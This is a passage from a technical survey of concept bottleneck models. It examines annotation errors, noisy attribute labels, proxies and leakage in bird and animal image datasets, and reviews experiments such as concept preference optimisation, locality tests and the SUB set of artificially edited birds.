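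This is an example of leakage, in which predicted concept values carry class information beyond what the named concepts mean. If leakage explains much of the result, the disappointing interventions reflect a weakness in the model as well as noise in the labels. Shin and colleagues' experiment does not separate these two causes.

Experts labelled the concepts in each skin image individually. Shin and colleagues used 22 of these concepts to predict whether a skin condition was benign or malignant. Correcting all 22 still left an error of about 29%, compared with 0% for the birds, because the concepts were incomplete and their values could differ between images of the same class.

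More recent experiments suggest that training on image-level labels is not enough to make a model predict attributes from what is visible in the image. Bader and colleagues trained independent bottleneck models on both versions of the bird labels. Concept accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 96.7% with class-level labels and 85.3% with image-level ones. The model trained on image-level labels was no better at detecting attributes in artificial images of birds with one feature changed. Image-level labels still correlate with species closely enough for a network to use species as a shortcut.

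New annotation can avoid the choice between a single worker's yes or no and a vote over the whole species. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, by Collins and colleagues, introduced *CUB-S*, in which annotators gave probabilities for all 28 groups of attributes on some of the test photographs. Someone unsure whether a belly was buff or brown could divide the probability between them, and the answer still described that particular bird. But most of the relabelled images have answers from only one person, and the researchers kept Koh's filter in their own experiments. The released data includes all 312 attributes, so other researchers can restore the red ones that the filter removes.

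## Annotation errors and their effect on concept models

Many wrong concept labels in these datasets are systematic errors, and each of the usual repairs works on only some kinds of error. Papers on concept models usually call every wrong label "noise", whatever caused it, which suggests random mistakes that average out over enough examples.

### Six kinds of error

| Error | Example | More workers per image | Certainty ratings | Majority vote over the class |
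|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A bird worker clicks "blue" for a black wing | Repair it | Miss it, because the worker believes the answer is right | Repairs it |
| Careless worker | An aPascal worker skims 64 attributes in under a minute | Help if the others are careful | Help little, because the ratings may be careless too | Repairs it if careless answers are a minority |
| Real ambiguity | A bird's belly is between buff and brown | Reveal the disagreement but cannot settle it | May reveal it | Keeps one colour or neither |
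| Hidden part | A branch covers a bird's leg | Do not help, because nobody can see the leg | Identify it, through the "not visible" code | Fills in the species' usual value |
| Missing positive | A SUN worker overlooks a wire | Help only if the others notice it | Miss it, because the worker has no doubt | Repairs it only if most workers notice the attribute |
| Class label false of the image | Animals with Attributes has "group" for a lone elephant | Help if they look at the image | Do not apply | Causes it, in the voted bird labels |

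Careless labeling is easier to deal with if a dataset records who gave each label. Researchers can then compare one worker with the rest and discard all of that person's labels, as the SUN team did. The published bird data does not identify the workers, according to *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, so nobody can remove a careless worker's labels from it.

Certainty ratings explain little of the disagreement in the bird data. Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels matched the original workers' answers in about 82% of cases overall, and in 84% of cases where the worker had chosen "definitely". If unsure workers had caused most of the mismatches, leaving out their less certain answers should have raised agreement much more. The remaining 16% probably includes confident mistakes, birds that look different from most of their species, and colours that lost a close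 vote.

Hidden parts are a problem even when the original labels are perfect. Developers usually crop and shift training photographs at random to give the network more variety. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* that this can remove the evidence for a concept. For example, a crop may cut off a bird's tail while the tail's labels stay the same.

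Some experimental evidence supports treating the labels of a hidden part as missing instead of setting them to 0. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) compared missing and wrong labels on several datasets. On ASIA, a small simulated dataset about lung disease, hiding 90% of the concept labels hardly changed task accuracy and lowered concept accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. Wrong labels did more damage overall because, unlike missing labels, they train the model to predict false values. The highest setting is a harsh test of wrong labels, however, since flipping 90% of yes/no labels reverses most of the dataset.

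### Deliberately corrupted labels

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of wrong labels by adding them on purpose. Their paper, *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, used the 112 voted bird attributes and the 85 attributes of AwA2. They flipped each concept label in the training data independently with a fixed probability. In separate tests, they replaced class labels with other classes chosen at random.

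The main model used Inception-v3, a standard image network, as the concept predictor g and a single linear layer as the class predictor f. The researchers trained the two parts independently. The table gives the results for corrupted concept labels.

| Concept labels flipped | Birds: task accuracy | Birds: concept accuracy | AwA2: task accuracy | AwA2: concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 86.5% | 78.5% |
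| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 85.5% | 78.4% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 82.3% | 78.1% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 41.9% | 75.3% |

At 40% noise, the bird model identified almost no species correctly. Its concept accuracy was 85.4%, but predicting 0 for every concept would give about 80%. Park and colleagues also found that concept alignment, which measures how well the model's internal representations match the true concepts, fell from 84.3% to 58.4%.

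AwA2 was more resistant to noise, probably because random errors average out better over its hundreds of photographs per class than over the bird dataset's roughly 30 training photographs per species. However, the AwA2 concept accuracy is oddly low even without noise. A program that named the animal correctly 86% of the time and copied the named animal's row from the table would match more than 86% of the labels.

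Wrong class labels did much less harm than wrong concept labels. Corrupting the concept labels alone lowered accuracy almost as much as corrupting both. Park and colleagues suggest that f, as a single linear layer, is too simple to memorise random class labels.

The drop to 4.0% also depends on how the model is trained. Training g and f jointly gave 50.1% task accuracy at 40% noise, but only 57.3% concept accuracy, far worse than always answering 0. A model that names half the birds correctly with such poor concept predictions is probably relying on leakage.

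Intervention did not fully reverse the effect of the noise. Replacing all 112 concept predictions with correct values gave the independently trained model a task accuracy of 99.8% without noise, 95.7% with 20% noise and 53.1% with 40%. With every concept value replaced, g no longer affects the result, so the remaining errors must come from f, which had learned the link between concepts and species from corrupted labels.

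### The most susceptible concepts

The losses were very uneven across concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if noise lowers its accuracy by more than the average for all 112 concepts. About 23% of the bird concepts were susceptible. At 40% noise, their accuracy was 39.6%, compared with 98.6% for the other concepts. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on f were all susceptible.

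Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts may be more ambiguous in meaning. They also note that randomly flipped labels can outnumber the correct positive labels for rare concepts, which seems the better explanation. Suppose ten species have a certain attribute, so about 300 of the 5,994 training photographs are labelled 1 for it. Flipping 40% of the labels leaves 180 correct 1s and adds about 2,280 false 1s, so only 7% of the 1s are correct. A network that learns little from such labels will tend to predict 0, which is right for the 190 species without the attribute and wrong for the ten that have it.

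If this is the main cause, the susceptible concepts for each species are mostly the ones it has. Their share, 23%, is close to the 20% of labels that are 1. It would also make sense for f to depend on them, since a species' own colours and markings are good evidence of that species.

The first remedy that Park and colleagues tested was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing training method that looks for network weights w that still work well after a small change ε:

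min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ].

Here L is the training error and ρ limits the size of the change. The method trains the network to keep its error low under the worst small change to its weights, which discourages solutions that depend on finely tuned values.

With 20% noise, SAM raised the bird model's task accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% and its accuracy on susceptible concepts from 66.5% to 70.3%. With 40% noise, task accuracy rose only from 4.0% to 5.0%. Task accuracy also rose without added noise, from 74.3% to 79.0%, so SAM may simply be a better way to train this model.

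The second remedy, which helped much more, was to correct the concepts with the most uncertain predictions, measured by entropy. With 20% noise and ordinary training, correcting ten random concepts raised task accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%, while correcting the ten most uncertain raised it to 82.0%. Adding SAM raised it further to 85.1%. With 40% noise, the same combination reached only 12.4%. All corrections came from the uncorrupted labels, so these figures assume that the person making the corrections never makes a mistake.

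### How real errors differ from random flips

Random flips mostly create false positives, because most labels are 0. An average bird photograph has about 22 attributes labelled 1 and 90 labelled 0. Flipping 20% of them removes about four correct 1s and adds 18 false ones, so half of the attributes now labelled 1 are wrong. Human annotators seem more likely to miss attributes than to add false ones. In the illustration based on the SUN team's checks, workers missed 644 attributes for every 56 they wrongly marked as present.

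Random flips are also unusually easy to repair by voting. A majority vote across a species' 30 training photographs restores the correct value about 89% of the time, even with 40% of the labels flipped. Koh's version of the bird labels had already been through such a vote, so its remaining errors are mainly ones that voting cannot remove.

Real annotation errors tend to cluster. Wings and tails are often out of view, and Saralajew and colleagues found that the two versions of the labels agree less on attributes of these parts. Annotators usually confuse a colour with a similar one, and poor light can affect the labels for several parts of a bird at once.

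Park and colleagues also tried noise that was more structured. They corrupted labels within related groups, such as wing colours, in one version and corrupted neighbouring concepts together in another. Task accuracy fell about as much as with independent flips, and concept accuracy fell slightly more at high noise levels. These errors still varied at random between photographs, whereas a habit shared by annotators, such as calling buff bellies brown, would affect the same species repeatedly.

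In a smaller experiment that comes closer to errors of this kind, they asked ChatGPT to fill in the bird attributes for each species. Its answers matched the existing labels only 21.8% of the time, presumably counting only the positive labels, since a table of zeros would match about 80% of all labels. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers still reached 68.5% task accuracy, 5.8 points less than with the usual labels.

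Labels that are wrong in the same way for every photograph of a species therefore do little harm to species recognition. If the labels give every cardinal a blue wing, f can learn that "blue wing" indicates a cardinal and predict the species correctly, although the explanation is false.

Concept accuracy can also fail to reveal such errors. Park and colleagues corrupted only the training labels, so a model that learned the errors scored lower on the test. Real mistakes usually appear in both the training and test labels, so a model that learns to repeat them is marked correct.

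### Training on labels that may be wrong

Penaloza and colleagues propose concept preference optimisation (CPO), a training method that relies less on each label. They adapted it from a method for training language models on people's preferences between answers. Ordinary training treats the concept label as correct, while CPO assumes only that the label is better than a value drawn at random from the model's own prediction. Training moves the prediction towards the label if the two values differ and leaves the model unchanged if they are the same.

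Suppose the model gives the labelled value a probability p. Ordinary training pushes the prediction towards the label with a strength of 1 − p. CPO makes the same push only when the random draw differs from the label, which happens with probability 1 − p, so its average strength is

(1 − p) × (1 − p) = (1 − p)².

Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort the training updates less under CPO than in ordinary training. If the model gives a label a probability of p = 0.5, for example, the strength of the update falls from 0.5 to 0.25. But correct labels also have less effect, and the reduction is small when a wrong label contradicts a confident model. At p = 0.1, the strength falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. The proof does not show that CPO can tell wrong labels from right ones, so the experiments are more important.

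In one experiment, the researchers changed labels within related groups, for example from red wings to brown. The table shows the results for jointly trained bird models. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random image with the concept higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Groups changed | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, CPO | Concept AUC, ordinary | Concept AUC, CPO |
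|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

CPO improved both measures at every noise level. Its task accuracy fell by only two points between 0% and 40% noise, but its concept AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.70. CPO thus preserved the species predictions much better than the concepts meant to explain them. On AwA2 at 40% noise, the two methods had almost the same task accuracy, about 88%, but CPO's concept AUC was much higher (0.89 versus 0.74).

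Penaloza and colleagues also used the certainty ratings workers gave when labeling the birds to decide where to add errors. They flipped 10% of the labels rated "definitely", 20% of those rated "probably", 30% of those rated as guesses and 40% of those marked "not visible". Task accuracy was 79.3% with CPO and 73.3% with ordinary training. Concentrating errors where workers had doubts is more realistic than spreading them evenly, but the scheme treats "not visible" as the lowest level of confidence instead of as a missing value.

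CPO may also make models' predictions less certain. In one photograph with the bird covered, the ordinary model gave a 0.01 probability of white underparts, while the CPO model gave a more sensible 0.53. Over the whole dataset, the two models' responses to covered areas differed modestly on average.

Models that represent uncertainty can still be vulnerable to wrong labels. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* explains that probabilistic concept bottleneck models represent each concept by a distribution instead of a single value and pass the uncertainty on to the class prediction. Penaloza and colleagues found these models extremely sensitive to flipped labels.

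Another option is to make f less dependent on any single concept. A linear layer adds up weighted concept scores, so one heavily weighted concept can make it go wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) instead compares all the predicted concepts with the pattern expected for each class. When the researchers corrupted up to half of the concept predictions at test time, this method lost less accuracy than a linear layer. This helps when g makes mistakes on a difficult photograph, but the experiment did not test wrong labels in the training data.

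### Labels that keep the annotator's doubt

All these methods start from labels of 0 or 1. Collins and colleagues instead collected probabilities for *CUB-S*, their relabelled set of bird photographs. They recruited 89 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each to annotate two photographs. For each of the 28 attribute groups, participants selected every option they thought plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each was.

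This produced 4,984 group annotations, covering at most 178 photographs, or about 3% of the test set. The researchers deliberately chose many difficult pictures. About half were ones that several trained models had misclassified, so results on *CUB-S* may not apply to typical bird photographs.

The researchers then checked whether people's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that options rated 70% likely were correct about 70% of the time. Most participants were fairly well calibrated, but partly because they correctly gave 0% to many rare options, such as purple. They tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. The comparison is approximate because the "correct" answers were averages of the original workers' labels for each species.

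Participants rarely chose "buff", even when it was appropriate. Like certainty ratings, probabilities cannot fix this, because someone who does not think of buff will give it 0% without feeling any doubt.

Collins and colleagues used the new labels to correct concept embedding models, a bottleneck variant that represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. Some corrections led to the right species, but others changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Training on uncertain labels reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. In simulations with handwritten digits, training on moderately uncertain labels made models more robust to uncertain corrections, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

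The older certainty ratings caused another problem because one rating covers all the options in a question. Interventions worked considerably less well when the researchers spread a worker's doubt over every beak shape, for example, than when they limited it to the plausible ones. The original form does not record which of these the worker meant, but *CUB-S* does.

Averaging the uncertain labels over a species also improved the results. Unlike a majority vote, an average records a 60% split as 0.6, but it still gives every photograph of the species the same label.

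### Audits

There appears to be no published audit in which experts checked a representative sample of the attribute labels against the photographs for the bird dataset, aPascal or Animals with Attributes. The SUN team came closest by grading about 1,200 of its own labels. The 82% agreement between the two versions of the bird labels does not measure accuracy, because a mismatch does not show which version is wrong, if either is.

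Researchers have checked class labels more thoroughly. Van Horn and colleagues found in 2015 that about 4% of the species labels in the bird dataset were wrong. Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues used the corrections to make a cleaned version, CUB++, for *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of how networks tell similar classes apart. They removed 252 photographs of birds that did not belong to any of the 200 species. For comparison, Penaloza and colleagues cite an estimate from *Bugs in the Data* (2022) that 12% of the animal photographs in ImageNet's validation set have the wrong label.

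Using CUB++ raised the accuracy of every method Anderson and colleagues tested by two to three percentage points. Koh and colleagues reported a gap of about the same size between their joint bottleneck and a standard network, so correcting the species labels can matter as much as the choice of model.

About 470 of the 11,788 photographs are labeled with the wrong species, so each is also given all the voted attributes of that species. The original workers' answers do not have this problem, because the workers described the bird in the picture without needing to know its name.

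Volunteer birders would be good candidates to audit the attributes. *Automated dataset generation for image recognition using the example of taxonomy* (2018) quotes Van Horn's finding that citizen scientists gave much better species labels than Mechanical Turk workers. The auditors would need to check 1s and 0s separately and distinguish absent attributes from those out of view.

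## Attributes that a model can infer from the class

Birds with a blue forehead usually have a blue crown too. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) lists these among the most strongly correlated attributes in the bird data. A model that detects only the forehead will therefore score well on both. An attribute can also be tied to a class. If all the yellow-crowned birds in a dataset belong to one species, a model can predict "yellow crown" by recognising that species from its wings, and its prediction will be correct on an ordinary test set.

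The forehead and the wings are proxies here, evidence that a model uses in place of the named attribute. Using a proxy differs from learning a wrong label because it can happen when every label is right. It also differs from leakage, which concerns the information that f receives. Suppose g gives "yellow crown" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another. Both scores mean "yes", but f can use the difference to tell the species apart. This leakage could occur even if g used only the crown to score the attribute, and a model that outputs only 0s and 1s could still get them from a proxy.

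### Wheels and metal

Farhadi and colleagues measured the problem in 2009 with the attributes "wheel" and "metallic", whose labels have a correlation of 0.71 in aPascal but only 0.17 in aYahoo. They trained a classifier for each attribute on aPascal and ran both on aYahoo, where the predictions had a correlation of 0.56. The classifiers had learned to associate the two attributes from cars and buses in aPascal and applied that association to aYahoo images, where it mostly did not hold.

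Their remedy was to select image features by comparing cars that have visible wheels with cars that don't. The system describes each object with 9,751 numbers that summarise its colours, textures, edges and small visual patterns, and the researchers trained a classifier to separate the two groups by minimising

(classification error) + α × (|w_1| + |w_2| + ... + |w_9751|),

where w_i is the weight on the i-th number and α sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so only the most useful features survive. Features that respond to metal are little use here because both groups of cars are metallic. The researchers did the same for motorbikes, buses and trains, pooled the surviving features, and used only those to train one wheel classifier on all the classes.

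With the selected features, the correlation between the predictions on aYahoo fell from 0.56 to 0.28. Accuracy in recognising new classes from written descriptions also improved, from 25.2% to 32.5%, and the share of correct reports of unexpected attributes rose from 24.5% to 47.3%.

Farhadi and colleagues did not expect any benefit on the aPascal test set, where metal still surrounds the wheels. *Not All Splits Are Equal* tests whether a model can recognise an attribute across classes that have little in common, such as "has four legs" in both dogs and chairs.

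### Where bird models look

One way to look for proxies is to draw a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect a particular output. Margeloiu and colleagues did this for bird models in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* Their main method, integrated gradients, gradually changes a meaningless image into the photograph and adds up each pixel's effect on the output along the way.

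For "wing pattern", the saliency maps covered the whole bird, whether the researchers had trained g and f jointly or independently. For "leg colour", none of the three saliency methods they tried highlighted the leg. They chose photographs for which the models had predicted the concept correctly, apparently from evidence elsewhere in the image.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps. In one model's maps for a Le Conte's sparrow, the outputs for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill all depended on much the same pixels.

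These maps are suggestive, but they are individual examples, and saliency methods can be misleading. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing methods might not suit concept bottleneck models. The part locations in the bird dataset allow a more systematic check. Saralajew and colleagues describe a test by Huang and colleagues, which checks whether the highest point on a concept's map falls near the part that workers had clicked. Most concepts in standard bottleneck models failed this test with each of eight image networks.

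### Hiding the part

A more direct test is to hide a part and see whether the prediction changes. Heidemann and colleagues edited the bill out of a bird photograph, and their model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. Its confidence stayed high for two of the three even after they removed the entire head.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on a larger scale in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* They define a model as respecting locality if its prediction for a concept depends only on the region of the image needed to determine that concept, such as the tail for tail colour.

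The researchers used the bird dataset's part locations to black out one part at a time. Each mask covered the pixels within 30% of the image's width from the centre of the part, except those closer to another part. They then measured how far each concept score moved, on a scale from 0 to 1:

change = |g(masked image)_j − g(original image)_j|,

where j is the concept. A model that looks at the tail to judge its colour should show a large change when the mask covers the tail and almost none when it covers an unrelated part.

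| Model, tested on birds | Average change, relevant part hidden | Average change, unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 |

Which part was hidden made almost no difference for any model, including the label-free model, which gets its concepts from language and vision-language models instead of human labels. Replacing the black masks with average colours gave similar results. The ordinary bottleneck did somewhat better on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. Its scores changed by 0.144 when the relevant object was hidden and by 0.095 when another object was hidden.

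Raman and colleagues are hopeful about concept embedding and probabilistic models, which did better in one of their tests on artificial images. On birds, though, these models barely responded to losing the part they were supposed to describe, as the low numbers in both columns show. Saralajew and colleagues interpret the numbers the same way, and found the same insensitivity when they covered parts in their own tests of concept embedding models.

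Raman and colleagues suggest that models may learn this from training photographs that hide the tail, since the label still gives its colour.

They also prove a result about how easily one concept can stand in for another. Suppose a model knows some concepts perfectly and has to guess a further one. Call a known concept value a clue if the unknown concept takes one particular value at least 1 − α of the time when the clue is present. If there are s clues and each is present in at least a share β of the images, a predictor that uses only the clues can achieve an error of at most

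α + (1 − β)^s.

For example, ten clues that are each 95% reliable and present in 30% of images give a bound of 0.05 + 0.7^10, or about 8%. The second term is the probability that none of the clues is present, and it is this small only if the clues occur roughly independently. Bird attributes are often correlated, so the bound may be too optimistic. But each attribute has 111 others that could serve as clues, and a real network can also use unnamed features.

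Models can respond to the wrong region even when attributes are uncorrelated. Raman and colleagues made simple images with a square or triangle in each of several positions, chosen independently so that one shape gave no information about another. Their networks learned every concept perfectly, but in the deepest ones, changing pixels elsewhere in the image could almost completely reverse a prediction about one shape. The researchers searched for the most damaging changes, so the result shows that the networks were sensitive to irrelevant pixels, not that they normally relied on them.

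A model forced to use a small region of an image may still use the wrong one. Saralajew and colleagues built bird models that compute each concept score from a single small patch, so they could trace each score to its patch. After training on class-level labels, these models often used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail.

### How strong a correlation has to be

Heidemann and colleagues also looked for proxies without editing any photographs. For each pair of concepts, they divided the test images into "dependent" ones, which had both concepts or neither, and "independent" ones, which had exactly one. A model that detects the two concepts separately should be about equally accurate on both groups.

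For pairs of bird attributes with a correlation close to 1, accuracy was lower on the independent images. For pairs with a strong negative correlation, such as "small" and "medium" size, accuracy was higher on those images, which would be expected if the model treats the presence of one attribute as evidence against the other. The comparison is imperfect because a species that breaks a common pattern may also be hard to classify for other reasons.

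To control for this, the researchers generated scenes with two to four 3D shapes and varied how often certain pairs appeared together, such as a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). They tested the models on new scenes in which the shapes appeared independently.

With the full training set of 10,000 images, accuracy on the icosphere dropped only once its correlation with the torus reached about 0.9. With less training data, it dropped at weaker correlations. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, the model was 99.5% accurate on the torus and 43.1% on the icosphere. It had learned to detect the torus, the more distinctive shape, and used it to predict the icosphere. A test set with the same correlation as the training data did not reveal the problem.

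Accuracy sometimes fell on a third concept as well. When cubes and cones always appeared together, accuracy on the cone was still 99.8%, but accuracy on the cube fell to 45.1% and accuracy on the cylinder to 80.7%. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the cube and cylinder normally share visual features, which the network never learned because it could use the cone to predict the cube. Training a separate network for each concept largely prevented the drop for the cylinder in this case but did not improve accuracy on the cube.

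Giving more weight to independent images in training worked better for correlated pairs. At a correlation of 0.94 between icosphere and torus, it raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. It cannot work at a correlation of 1, because there are no independent images.

### Birds with one attribute changed

*SUB*, by Bader and colleagues, is a set of 38,400 artificial bird images in which each bird has one substituted attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. This image can show whether a model looks at the crown or infers its color from the species. It had to be generated because real blue jays have blue crowns.

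The researchers used FLUX, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by repeatedly predicting the remaining noise and removing some of it. A prompt for a blue jay with a yellow crown tended to produce an ordinary blue jay, so they generated two images at once from the same starting noise, one from that prompt and the other from a prompt for any bird with a yellow crown.

At each step, the program compares the two noise predictions, e and e′, at every point i. Where they are similar, both images use the average,

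(e_i + e′_i) / 2,

and where they differ more, each image keeps its own prediction. At first the program averages nearly everything, which ties the jay closely to the yellow-crowned bird. It then gradually loosens the connection so that the two images can develop separately, and the researchers throw the second one away. Patterns and beak shapes were harder to change than colours, so for these they used a particular species as the guide, such as a song sparrow for a striped breast.

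Most of the work went into choosing which images to keep:

1. The researchers chose 33 species that FLUX could draw reliably. A separate bird classifier had to recognise all 20 trial images of a species.
2. They chose 45 attributes that InternVL, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures, could identify in real bird photographs with at least 90% accuracy.
3. They generated 500 images for each of 1,485 combinations of species and attribute, or over 700,000 in total. InternVL rejected images without the new attribute, and they kept the 50 about which it was most confident. Combinations with fewer than 50 acceptable images were dropped, which left 831.
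4. People checked 40 images per attribute. The researchers then removed unreliable attributes, along with combinations in which too much of the bird had changed or the species already had the attribute.

The final set has 768 species-attribute combinations, drawn from 33 species and 32 attributes, with 50 images for each combination. Concept bottleneck models usually learn 112 attributes, which include 17 of these 32, so the tests of these models use only those 17.

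The table shows how often each model detected the new attribute and how often it correctly stopped predicting the old one. The last column gives each model's accuracy on all 112 attributes in real test photographs.

| Model | Training labels | New attribute detected | Old attribute no longer predicted | Accuracy on real birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | Class-level | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
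| Joint bottleneck | Class-level | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| One network per concept | Class-level | 0.4% | 100.0% | 79.4% |
| Concept embedding model | Class-level | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | Image-level | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | Image-level | 27.1% | 67.1% | 86.0% |
| Human volunteers | None | 94.0% | 96.8% | Not tested |

Bader and colleagues point out that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. This comparison is a little unfair, because a model that rarely predicts any attribute will also score below 50%. The version with one network per concept seems to predict 0 almost every time, which would explain both its perfect score on old attributes and its 79.4% on real birds, where about 80% of the labels are 0.

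The two SUB columns are better read together. Always answering "no" averages 50% across them, as does tossing a coin. The independent bottleneck averages 46% with class-level labels and 53% with image-level ones. Image-level training made the model better at rejecting the old attribute but worse at detecting the new one, which may only mean that it answered "no" more often. The concept embedding model has the best average, at 66%, although its accuracy on real birds is barely higher than always answering 0 would give.

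Training on the annotators' confidence instead of yes/no labels made the bottleneck models' predictions even more conservative. With either kind of label, the models detected the new attribute in only 6% to 13% of images.

The errors on old attributes are the best evidence that models infer attributes from the species. The independent bottleneck trained on class-level labels still predicted the old attribute in 48% of the images, even though it was no longer there. In one published example, a model shown a blue jay with a yellow crown predicted exactly the labels for an ordinary blue jay.

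Bader and colleagues also tested six vision-language models, including CLIP, by asking them to choose one option from each group of attributes or "none". These models had not been trained on the species' rows of labels. They chose the new attribute in 39% to 47% of images, well above the 9% expected by chance but far below the 92% that people achieved. They chose the old attribute in 18% to 27%, two to three times the rate expected by chance. Training on huge collections of images and text evidently reduces the problem but does not solve it.

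### Objections to artificial birds

One objection to SUB is that models trained on photographs may do badly on any generated image, even if they look at the right part. People had little trouble with the images, but people are good at interpreting unfamiliar kinds of picture. A bird classifier's results are more relevant. It recognised the trial images of all 33 species, although the researchers selected the species for this reason. The most useful control would be each model's concept accuracy on unaltered generated birds, which Bader and colleagues do not report. Still, unfamiliar image quality alone would not explain why models so often choose the attribute that has been replaced.

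The generator also sometimes changed more than it was supposed to. In the human checks, 27 of the 33 species were recognisable in more than half of their images, but only ten were recognisable in over 90%. If an edited blue jay is no longer recognisable, it is reasonable for a model not to treat it as a blue jay, but failing to detect its yellow crown is still a mistake. The filtering, if anything, makes the test easier, because it keeps the images in which another model could detect the new attribute most clearly.

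Inferring a bird's crown colour from its species will nearly always work, so a program that only identifies birds does not need to recognise a pelican with a pink crown. That ability matters more if the goal is to explain a prediction, or to describe a real bird that looks different from most of its species.

### Leakage and swapped detectors

Besides being computed from proxies, a concept score can contain information other than the concept, which is called leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage with the knee X-rays by training bottleneck models that had only one concept. When f receives only a score for one symptom, it should not predict the arthritis grade much better than a model given the true value of that symptom. With the true values, the typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80 grades, depending on the symptom. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50,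 so their scores evidently also carried information about the grade itself. Independently trained models, whose training does not reward this, had errors of 0.58 to 0.79.

For birds, Saralajew and colleagues estimated how well the concepts alone predict the species. They trained classifiers on the workers' original labels for each photograph, without the photograph itself, and the best one identified 37.5% of the birds correctly. Widely used concept models identify more than 70%. Some of this gap is legitimate, because a network can detect shades and details that a worker's yes-or-no label omits, and because the workers made mistakes. The researchers therefore treat 37.5% as a rough reference point rather than a limit.

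They then measured how accurately a new classifier could identify the species from a model's concept scores. Accuracy was 72% when g could use the whole image, but fell to 43%, close to the reference point, when each score had to come from a small patch. Most of the additional species information had therefore come from features spread over a larger area of the bird or its surroundings.

Concept embedding models can also leak information because f receives a list of numbers for each concept as well as the score shown to the user. Saralajew and colleagues could not reconstruct these models' predictions from the scores alone, so a person who inspects the scores sees only part of what determined the answer.

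Leakage can be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete. For instance, Koh's 112 attributes include no red ones, so a model may need another way to pass on the information that a bird is red. However, a concept's score then contains information that the concept's name doesn't describe.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, test for leakage by swapping parts between models. They train several bottleneck models separately and connect the concept detector g from one to the classifier f from another. If "yellow crown" means the same thing in both models, the combination should work about as well as the originals. But f will be less accurate with another model's g if each detector and classifier pair has learned its own way of encoding information in the concept scores.

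They first tried this on artificial images of coloured shapes with ten concepts and five classes, varying the weight λ that joint training gives to concept errors.

| λ | Accuracy with own detector | Accuracy with swapped detector | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With the smallest λ, the models still classified almost every image correctly, but swapped pairs did no better than guessing among five classes. Their concept predictions were also close to guesses. Training each detector with five classifiers at once and randomly hiding some concept scores from each classifier made private codes less useful. At λ = 0.1, this raised accuracy after a swap from 26.1% to 48.6%.

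On the bird data, the researchers trained five joint models with λ = 1 and the 112 voted attributes. Swapping lowered the average accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%, but the detectors still disagreed about some individual birds. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five detectors gave "grey leg" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird, which is also dark all over.

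Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that concept detection on the bird data is mostly reliable. The swaps show that the five models use the concept scores in nearly the same way, which is good evidence that each model isn't encoding information in the scores in its own way. They are much weaker evidence that the models detect the named attributes, because the voted labels give every model the same set of attribute values to learn for each species. Five detectors that recognised the species and output its attribute values would be perfectly interchangeable, even if none of them used the part of the image that shows the crown.

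## Scoring concept predictions against human labels

Concept accuracy is easy to misread even when every label is right, because most of the labels are 0.

### Always answering "absent"

For a single yes/no concept, every test photograph falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP), where the model and the label both say "present"; true negatives (TN), where both say "absent"; false positives (FP), where only the model says "present"; and false negatives (FN), where only the label does. Accuracy is the share of photographs on which the two agree:

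accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).

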